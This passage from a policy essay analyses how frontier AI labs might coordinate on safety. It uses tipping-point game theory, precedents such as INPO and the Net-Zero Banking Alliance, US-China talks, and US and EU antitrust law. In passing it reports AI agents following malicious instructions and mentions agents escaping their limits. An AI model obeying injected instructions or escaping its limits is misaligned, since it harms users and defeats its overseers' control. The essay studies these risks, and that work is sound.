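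The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can happen in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In an agreement with five members, suppose the first would leave because of political pressure alone, the second once one member had left, the third once two had, and so on. If the first left, everyone else would follow. But if the second member would stay until two others had left, only the first would leave. Two groups with almost the same views can therefore end up with opposite results, and an outsider could not easily predict which would survive.

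All the American banks faced the same attorneys general and the same new government, so their exits were not purely a chain reaction. The order still mattered, because each departure made the remaining banks more conspicuous. No bank faced a penalty for leaving.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had achieved little before it fell apart. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, used European lending records to compare banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks did not cut lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted any more than other banks did. Their borrowers were no more likely than other banks' borrowers to set climate targets.

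### What the successes had in common

| Case | Who could break the agreement | Who could see it | What followed a breach | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 180 chemical companies | Few people before 2005, then outside auditors | No expulsions in the first decade | No faster fall in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | Every nuclear utility (26 in 2011) | Inspectors, the other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | Low grades, higher premiums and, at Peach Bottom, closure | Almost no emergency shutdowns by 1997, with no non-members for comparison |
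| Genetic engineering | Biologists who knew the new methods | Colleagues and journals | Loss of federal funding, from 1976 | No known breach of the pause |
| ISO 14001 | Each certified facility | Outside auditors and government inspectors | Loss of the certificate, or legal penalties | Better compliance with the law |
| Ban on liquor advertising | Each distiller | Everybody | Nothing | Held on television for 48 years, then ended within five months |
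| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | More than 140 banks | Anyone who read the banks' reports | Nothing | No detectable change in lending, and closed after four and a half years |

A shared reputation brought both the utilities and the chemical companies together, so it does not explain why some industries succeeded and others failed. A chemical company, however, could improve its reputation without reducing its pollution. Having few members probably helps, since INPO had only 26 member utilities in 2011, while Responsible Care had about 180 companies and the banks' alliance had more than 140 members. But there were never many large distillers, and they also gave up.

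Inspection seems to be necessary when a breach is hard to see, but Responsible Care's experience with auditors suggests that it isn't enough. The clearest difference is that the utilities, the biologists after 1976 and the certified facilities each faced a public body that could close a plant, withdraw money or impose a fine. In an essay for the Tuck School, King similarly argues that effective programmes discipline members through outside campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

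Six cases can't prove this, and they are not a random sample. People write about self-regulation when it famously works or collapses, so agreements that quietly faded are missing. Industries also don't adopt it at random. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people already regarded as unsafe or untrustworthy. The conditions also tend to occur together. INPO had few members, frequent inspections, an insurer, a regulator and little competition, so we can't separate their effects.

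A regulator in reserve does not help if it doesn't know when to act. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a voluntary programme in which the largest investment banks assessed their own risks, and it relied on those banks to tell it when to step in. In 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

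The frontier labs meet some of these conditions. The group is small, since six companies signed the accord. The labs share a reputation to some extent, because the Hugging Face incident brought calls for restraint on all of them. Inspection is at an early stage. Anthropic gives outsiders lasting access, and the other signers have until the end of December to hire an auditor.

The AI labs have no equivalent of the NRC. The European Union can fine them, and the US government froze Anthropic's models in June 2026, but not because an inspector had found problems with the company's safety work. The labs also compete far more fiercely than the nuclear utilities did. The accord looks more like Responsible Care after 2005 than like INPO, because its auditors will report to the company's own board and no agency expects their findings.

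Part of this could change without a new regulator. The signers already plan to meet regularly, so they could let the auditors present each company's results to the other five chief executives, as INPO's president does. They could also instruct the auditors to report serious problems to the federal centre that tests AI models. The centre could not close a lab, but a lab that ignored its auditor would then have to expect the government and its rivals to know.

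## What happens when a company or a country stays outside?

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, which also build powerful models, did not. How much that matters depends on the kind of danger. For some dangers, a large enough group of careful labs gives the remaining labs a reason to follow, but for others a single holdout can leave everybody exposed.

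### The hockey helmet

In the late 1960s, Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a hockey stick. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a player who told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". The player thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but kept playing without one. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots.

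The players gave several reasons for going bareheaded, and two of them lead to different games. Some players feared ridicule, which fades as more players wear helmets. Each new helmet makes the next one easier to put on, until everyone still bareheaded would rather wear one too, a process called tipping. Other players thought a helmet would make them play worse. A player who believes this expects to do better without one whatever the others do, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma and will wear one only if a rule requires it. The league imposed such a rule in 1979 but exempted players already under contract.

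Schelling pointed out that a group can benefit from restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. He used k for the smallest number of players who are better off restraining themselves together than if nobody did. For example, whaling ships that respect a quota can benefit from it, but not if too many other ships hunt without limit. Players outside the group do better still, so they may never join.

### How many labs does it take?

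Heal and Kunreuther (2010) worked out when outsiders join. They define a tipping set as a group that, by switching, makes switching the best choice for everyone else. In one of their examples, ten players can each stay put and get 4, or move and get 1 for every other player who moves. Nobody wants to move first, but once five have moved, each of the rest gets 5 by joining.

Suppose five AI labs are in a similar position. Customers, staff and insurers come to expect care as more labs adopt it, so the payoff from care rises by 1.75 for each other lab that is careful. Each of those labs also raises the payoff from racing, because it lowers the danger, but by only 0.5.

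| Other labs that are careful | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from care** | 2 | 3.75 | 5.5 | 7.25 | 9 |
| **Payoff from racing** | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |

The tipping number is three. If three of the five labs commit to care, a fourth gets a payoff of 7.25 by joining them and 6.5 by racing. Once the fourth joins, the fifth gets 9 by joining and 7 by racing. If only two labs commit, each of the others still does better by racing unless another joins too.

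The three founders get 5.5 each even if nobody follows, more than the 5 they would get if everyone raced, so three is also Schelling's k. But a founder that expected the other two labs to stay out could get 6 by going back to racing. The founders therefore need either confidence that the others will follow or a contract that binds all three. Labs could also leave one after another, much as the banks left their climate alliance. If two labs left a group of five, each of the remaining three would do better by racing.

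The number of founders needed depends on the payoff from racing. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a lab gets 8 if it races while four others are careful, and that this payoff rises evenly from 5 when no others are careful. Three careful labs then leave a fourth indifferent between racing and being careful (7.25 either way), so four would have to commit. Anything that makes careless labs less attractive to customers or staff can reduce the number needed.

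Labs also differ in influence, which the table leaves out. Heal and Kunreuther found that, under simplifying assumptions, the smallest tipping set consists of the players whose switch does most to make switching worthwhile for others. Their earlier paper, *Interdependent Security* (2004), showed that the cheapest way to tip the rest is through the smallest coalition able to do it. A government with a limited budget for incentives should therefore start with one or two influential labs before spreading the money across the industry.

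This shortcut does not work in a weakest-link game. Suppose three of the five labs commit, with the payoffs used earlier for that game. If one of the other two labs races, the other gets 2 by being careful and 5 by racing, so both may go on racing, which leaves the three committed labs with 2 each. Heal and Kunreuther's result requires every new member to make joining more attractive, but here the first three do not. Only a group of four makes the last lab want to join, and even that fails if the last lab prefers to race whatever the others do.

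### Misuse, accidents and speed

AI poses several kinds of danger, and they don't all work like the same game.

Misuse is close to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will give it, so four labs with good filters achieve little if the fifth has none. A careless developer whose models are still too weak to help does not yet undermine the other labs' filters, but it will as it catches up.

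An accident inside one lab is different, because each careful lab removes its own share of the risk. Suppose a careless lab has a 2% chance each year of an accident that harms everyone, and a careful lab has none. Five careless labs together run a yearly risk of 9.6%. If three of them become careful, the risk falls to 4%, even if the other two never follow.

Accidents can also produce tipping. Heal and Kunreuther began with airline security after the attacks of September 2001. An airline that screens its own luggage can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't, so screening is worth more to each airline when more of the others do it. Similarly, a lab has more reason to spend money on preventing its own accidents if a rival's accident is unlikely to destroy the business anyway.

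An agreement to slow the race for more capable models could work for a time without the labs that are well behind, but it would need nearly all the leaders. A leading lab feels the most pressure from rivals that could overtake it soon, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger also depends on the more capable firm. A group of participants that is large enough this year may be too small next year if another lab catches up.

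### Companies outside the agreements

Few companies stay outside every commitment. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but signed the accord. Mistral signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments but still had no published safety framework in mid-2026. Signatures are therefore a poor guide to which labs are the weak links.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+. Three companies failed: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and its experts include prominent critics of the industry, so the ranking is probably more useful than the grades. xAI signed the White House accord two months later, so the agreement includes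 one of the least careful labs by this measure.

Outsiders can also weaken the commitments of those inside. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some had made their conduct depend on what competitors did. Each retreat leaves the remaining labs with fewer careful peers, as when the number of careful labs in the table falls from four to three.

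Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a harder problem. Users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't take back the copies. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that open-weight models, several of them Chinese, had narrowed the gap with the best closed models to less than a year in some cases. A frontier lab's filters against misuse may therefore delay access to a comparable unfiltered model by less than a year. That delay is useful if somebody uses it, for instance, to fix the software flaws that a new model can find.

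A follower can also be dangerous without catching up. *Red Lines*, a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security on seven Chinese developers, argues for judging models by what they can do and not only by how far they trail the leaders. It reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the leaders' progress doesn't make a follower above that level any safer.

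### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not among these first signers. The companies promised to:

- set up safety teams and decide what risks are acceptable
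- test models before releasing or updating them
- protect training data and users' data
- secure the software and hardware their systems run on
- tell the public what their models can do and where they might fail
- research the risks of new systems such as agents and robots

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw strong similarities between the Chinese text and the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese text leaves out the parts of the Seoul promise from which a rival would learn most. It sets no deadline for publishing a framework and doesn't commit anyone to withhold a model that is too dangerous. Its priorities for testing large models are general reasoning and performance in fields such as health care, finance and law, and it doesn't mention weapons.

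There is little evidence that the alliance's commitments have had an effect. The alliance's secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. In July 2025, CAICT and other institutes released an expanded version of the commitments that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. This may mean little, because the July text was largely a plan for further work and several companies had just published their own reports on how they were carrying out the first version.

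Outside checks are less favorable. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT reported in November 2025 that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Eight months later, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) had still not published safety frameworks. It attributed their scores largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiatives.

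In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, participants at Shanghai's World AI Conference similarly reported that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of complying with the rules, and that regulators were mainly concerned with political content and information security. But in 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, and it tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, which shows continued interest, though not yet results.

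An American lab that reads the 2024 commitments learns that DeepSeek has promised to test its models, but not what result would make DeepSeek stop. The commitments should therefore do little to raise the lab's estimate of how careful DeepSeek will be. However, if Chinese labs do what their regulators require, Beijing could bring them all into an agreement at once. Two governments that could each guarantee their own labs' compliance would face a game much closer to the two-lab table than to the five-lab one.

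### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China had held official talks on AI before, starting in Geneva in May 2024. Those first talks were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

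Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks, and the first took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

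The United States and China agreed to two arrangements on AI, which their governments described in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China's State Council said it would be in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The English version of the Chinese statement says "AI".

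The two accounts were further apart after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | What the American side said | What the Chinese side said |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | The two countries had agreed on some "guardrails", which Trump did not specify | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Military decisions | Humans should always be involved when AI is used | No written statement after the talks mentioned this |
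| International regulation | Trump rejected it | Xi called for cooperation on safety |

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported the Chinese wording on human control, and Voice of America reported the gap in the written statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the claim about military decisions in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Euronews reported the split over regulation in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

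The incident channel is the most practical of these results. If agents from an American lab broke into Chinese computers by accident, a quick call could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. The channel would help much less with the race, because it wouldn't show either government whether the other's labs were holding back. Undefined "guardrails" wouldn't show this either. A rule that humans must always be involved in military decisions is more specific, but a human who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds would satisfy it, and no outsider could distinguish that from careful review.

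### Does slowing down hand over the lead?

Labs and governments often cite outsiders as their reason for not slowing down. They argue that if careful labs hold back and careless ones don't, the careless ones will build the most powerful models. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every leading lab's call for a pause in 2026 depended on several American and Chinese companies stopping together, and that none of the labs had offered to go first. Martin sees a collective fatalism behind this, a belief that if anyone can invent the technology, somebody eventually will.

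The argument holds for a permanent pause by some labs, which would only change who arrives first. It is weaker against a temporary or partial slowdown, because labs that are ahead have time to spare. Suppose a group of labs is eight months ahead of an outsider that never slows down. The last column shows how much extra time the group has had for safety work when the outsider catches up, compared with developing the same models at full speed.

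| Group's speed | Lead lost each month | Time until the outsider draws level | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 months | 80 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 0.5 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| Full pause | 1 month | 8 months | 8 months |

The group can therefore use its lead for safety work, but only once. Each month of extra safety work shortens the lead by a month, however much the group slows down. A mild 10% slowdown uses up only 1.2 months of lead a year, and the group can end it if the outsider turns out to be faster than expected. The outsider may also agree to join in the meantime. But if serious danger is only a year away, the slowdown will have added little more than five weeks of safety work.

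The group loses less of its lead if the follower learns by copying the leaders' published methods and released models, because the follower then slows down when they do. If the leaders slow down by 10% and the follower's speed falls by half as much, the group loses only 0.6 months of lead a year. Labs could also save their lead until their models are dangerous enough for the extra time to matter most, but competition among the leaders may use it up first, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*.

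The argument also assumes that the outsider is less careful, but each side can believe this of the other. If the United States and China both do, they face the two-lab game again, except that governments find it harder to inspect each other than companies do.

The United States has tried to extend its lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips, and it tightened those limits just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A longer lead gives American labs more time to spend on safety. But some people the Asia Society spoke to in China said the chip shortage left their labs with less computing power for safety tests. The limits also give Beijing a reason to suspect that an American proposal to slow down together is a plan to stay ahead.

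## Does competition law let labs coordinate?

Even if every frontier lab were willing to slow down together, an American court might treat their agreement as a cartel. Competition (antitrust) law assumes that customers do best when companies compete, and a joint slowdown is an agreement to compete less.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by letting them make a product that none could make alone. The plaintiff can then answer that a less restrictive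 agreement would have done as well.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. The best known is price-fixing, and another is limiting output, which has the same effect. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake a fifth less bread, the price rises much as if they had fixed it. Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

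The Supreme Court has left a little room for competitors to agree to limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it said that it ordinarily condemns such limits outright, but it still considered the justifications for a cap on televised college football games, because a sports league can't exist without some joint rules. It then struck down the cap. AI labs would find it harder to get a court to consider their justifications, since each lab can build and sell a model without the others.

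The penalties are large. Customers can sue for three times their losses and collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. If 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a slowdown makes a year's subscription worth 10% less to them, their losses are $480 million and the labs would owe $1.44 billion.

Legal risk therefore changes the payoffs in the two-lab table. Suppose it lowers the payoff from joint care from 9 to 8.5 but leaves the other payoffs unchanged, because customers lose little if either lab races. A lab now has to be about 86% sure that its rival will take care before care is the better choice, up from 75%. If legal risk lowers the payoff from joint care by more than 1, joint care is no longer an equilibrium.

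American courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so an illegal assurance contract would bind nobody.

### How a public promise becomes an agreement

Section 1 applies only if companies have agreed on something. A lab may slow down for its own reasons, even if it expects its rivals to notice and follow. But an agreement doesn't have to be written, binding or even spoken.

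In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. It asked each distributor to impose a minimum ticket price on cinemas that showed its films later. The distributors largely did as he asked, and there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it with each other. The Supreme Court still found an illegal agreement, because each distributor had gone along knowing that the plan required the others to take part.

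Each distributor could see who else had received the letter, so the plan was close to common knowledge. The better a message is at selecting an equilibrium, the more it looks to a court like an invitation the companies accepted.

A conditional pledge can cause antitrust trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers, told investors on a public call that it would stop undercutting its only major rival if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of inviting collusion, and Valassis settled in 2006. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so has a similar form, but Valassis wanted higher prices and had no safety reason for its offer.

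As Felstead points out, the central difficulty is that the steps that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. Labs have to commit themselves, notify each other of failed tests, verify that everyone has stopped and penalise anyone who hasn't. A lab could reduce its legal risk by leaving these steps out, but its rivals would then have little reason to trust it.

### Ranking the devices by legal risk

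The table follows Felstead's assessment of the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, from the least exposed to the most.

| Device | What the labs agree with each other | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every lab obeys a statute | Nothing | Almost none |
| Each lab makes its own pledge | Nothing, if each decides alone | Low |
| Each lab signs with the same auditor | Nothing directly, but one lab's failed test stops the others | Moderate |
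| The labs sign a joint agreement to pause | When to stop and when to restart | High, and possibly illegal per se |

Among the devices other than the statute, those with less legal risk also reassure rivals less. Separate pledges reassure rivals least, while a joint agreement reassures them most but is the most likely to end in court.

The auditor spares the labs from showing each other their training plans, which helps because antitrust law discourages rivals from sharing commercially sensitive information. But if each contract takes effect only once all the labs have signed, a court could easily infer that the labs had agreed with each other, as the film distributors had. The labs would be safer if the auditor published each result and left each lab to decide how to respond, but they would then be back to deciding separately.

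Most other safety work carries less legal risk because it doesn't reduce what anyone produces. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several such collaborations, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, and sharing computing power for safety research. A 1984 law that Congress later extended also lowers the risk of joint research. Courts must judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that register with the government are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The protection generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pause would.

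In 2004, Congress extended some of this protection to standards bodies that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would at first leave out Meta and many developers of open models, so it might have to widen its membership to qualify.

### Two precedents on good intentions

The labs' natural defence is that they slowed down to keep people safe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The Society argued that low bids would lead engineers to do careless work and endanger the public.

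The Court called this "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. It said that even under the rule of reason, judges ask how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good. It added that exempting dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". A lab arguing that racing makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

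The labs' situation differs from the engineers' in ways that might help the labs. The engineers' rule kept fees out of the client's decision, and clients could judge for themselves whether a cheap engineer was worth the risk. But a customer who buys a faster, less careful AI model may endanger millions of people who never bought anything. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test. He also doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend years finding out, especially since state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Banks began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance even though no court had ruled against them.

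The broadcasters' code shows how much a single lawsuit can undo. For decades the National Association of Broadcasters limited how many minutes of advertising its member television stations should carry each hour, and its code also barred short commercials for two or more unrelated products. The Justice Department sued in 1979. In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene held the rule on short commercials illegal per se because it made small advertisers buy more time than they needed. He left the limits on advertising minutes for trial.

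That trial never took place. The broadcasters suspended their advertising rules, settled with the government later that year and abolished the entire code in January 1983. The government had not challenged the provision against hard liquor advertisements, but it disappeared with the rest. An AI safety standard could also be abandoned entirely if it combined sensible tests with one clause that a court found illegal, so labs would be wise to keep any limit on speed and their testing rules in separate documents.

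Greene's decision to allow a trial is mildly encouraging for the labs. He did not automatically condemn the cap on advertising minutes, a limit on output that many viewers probably welcomed. But the broadcasters never had to prove their case, so it's unclear whether a public benefit of that kind would have been enough to uphold the rule.

Informal government approval does not give companies immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that only approval under the procedure Congress had set could protect them. If the signers of the White House accord used their regular meetings to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI, the president's part in bringing them together would not be a defence.

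### The argument over a waiver

Labs were worried about this well before 2026. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission to the US government in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that the government should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

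Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. He and Amodei disagreed less than it seems, because Amodei had proposed several steps with different legal risks. Altman was right that a lab acting alone can admit embedded evaluators without anyone's permission. Labs can also do a good deal of joint testing under the rule of reason. But Altman's reply doesn't resolve the legal risk of a joint limit on the rate of progress.

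Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They trace the alleged coordination to the employees' statement in July. They don't object to a lab slowing down alone, or to labs asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

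The plaintiffs can argue, as the government did in *Interstate Circuit*, that Amodei publicly invited his rivals to join a plan and that they accepted within hours. But they would struggle to identify what the rivals accepted, because the only specific step was Altman's promise to match the evaluators, and nobody named a speed. The request for a waiver also suggests that Amodei thought the real agreement was still to come. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. The case could therefore end before anyone examines the labs' internal messages.

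News coverage had reported no ruling by early December 2026. A dismissal would show that lab leaders can praise a slowdown in public without breaking the law. It would show much less about the legality of a real pacing agreement, which would contain the specific promises that this suit seems to lack.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, but the labs had less guidance in 2026 than two years earlier. At the end of the Biden administration, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. This left companies without a general guide, and on 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). They were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S.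 Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommended that the agencies not challenge research partnerships whose members have a combined market share of up to 25%. The leading labs probably have far more than that, so they would need guidance written specifically for safety work. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for such guidance, and he would like the agencies to describe when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

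Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested that the labs ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition. The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers show a range of expert opinion but not how common each view is.

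Guidance describes what federal officials will do, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, as the September lawsuit shows. Amodei's waiver would have the same limit unless Congress authorised it.

The Defense Production Act already provides stronger protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, if the attorney general finds that nothing less restrictive would achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Whether the Act could cover a slowdown in AI is untested, and using it that way would require the president's support.

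### Cover for collusion

Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration dismissed the labs' request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect them from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

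History supports these critics. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep a plastic alternative out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic, which lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

An older case more closely resembles an agreement to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay cleaner cars, by agreeing that none would install new equipment before the others. The companies settled without admitting it. AI labs that promised not to outpace each other could likewise agree, openly or not, to stop competing on safety, which would end Amodei's race to the top.

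The objection about moats is strongest against a deal that freezes everyone's position, because the leaders would keep their lead without having to compete for it. It's weaker against an exemption for talks about testing, because a new company would have little to fear from them if it could attend too.

Advocates argue that a narrow law can allow cooperation on safety without allowing collusion. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to protect AI companies that work together in good faith against threats such as the theft of models, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system. The bill would still forbid price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that once companies can share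 warnings without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

Senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). A related House amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would protect a company only if it proved that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose. A lab could still be sued and would have to win in court, and a lab that also made money from a slowdown might struggle to prove that it had acted exclusively for that purpose.

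The senators' list of permitted purposes also doesn't mention slowing development. It does include loss of control, so labs could probably warn each other about an AI agent that had escaped its limits and coordinate their response. An agreement to train every later model more slowly would require a much broader reading of the same words.

Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. His argument is persuasive for testing, incident reports and common standards. For a joint speed limit, the cleanest solution is a statute that tells every lab when to stop, because labs that obeyed it would not be conspiring with each other. Felstead considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

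### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is stricter than the Sherman Act in one way, because it expressly names agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million after carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had the technology and held it back, and critics fear AI labs would do roughly the same.

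EU law lets companies defend any agreement by showing that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to society can count if the affected customers are largely among the people who gain, and anyone who uses an AI model would gain from avoiding a catastrophe. The labs would still have to prove that the danger was real and that nothing short of a joint slowdown would reduce it.

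The EU's rules on joint research are less useful for a pause. In the passage Felstead quotes, part of the justification for cooperation is that it brings new products to market sooner. A European defence would also not protect labs in the United States, where the leading companies are based and their customers have already sued.
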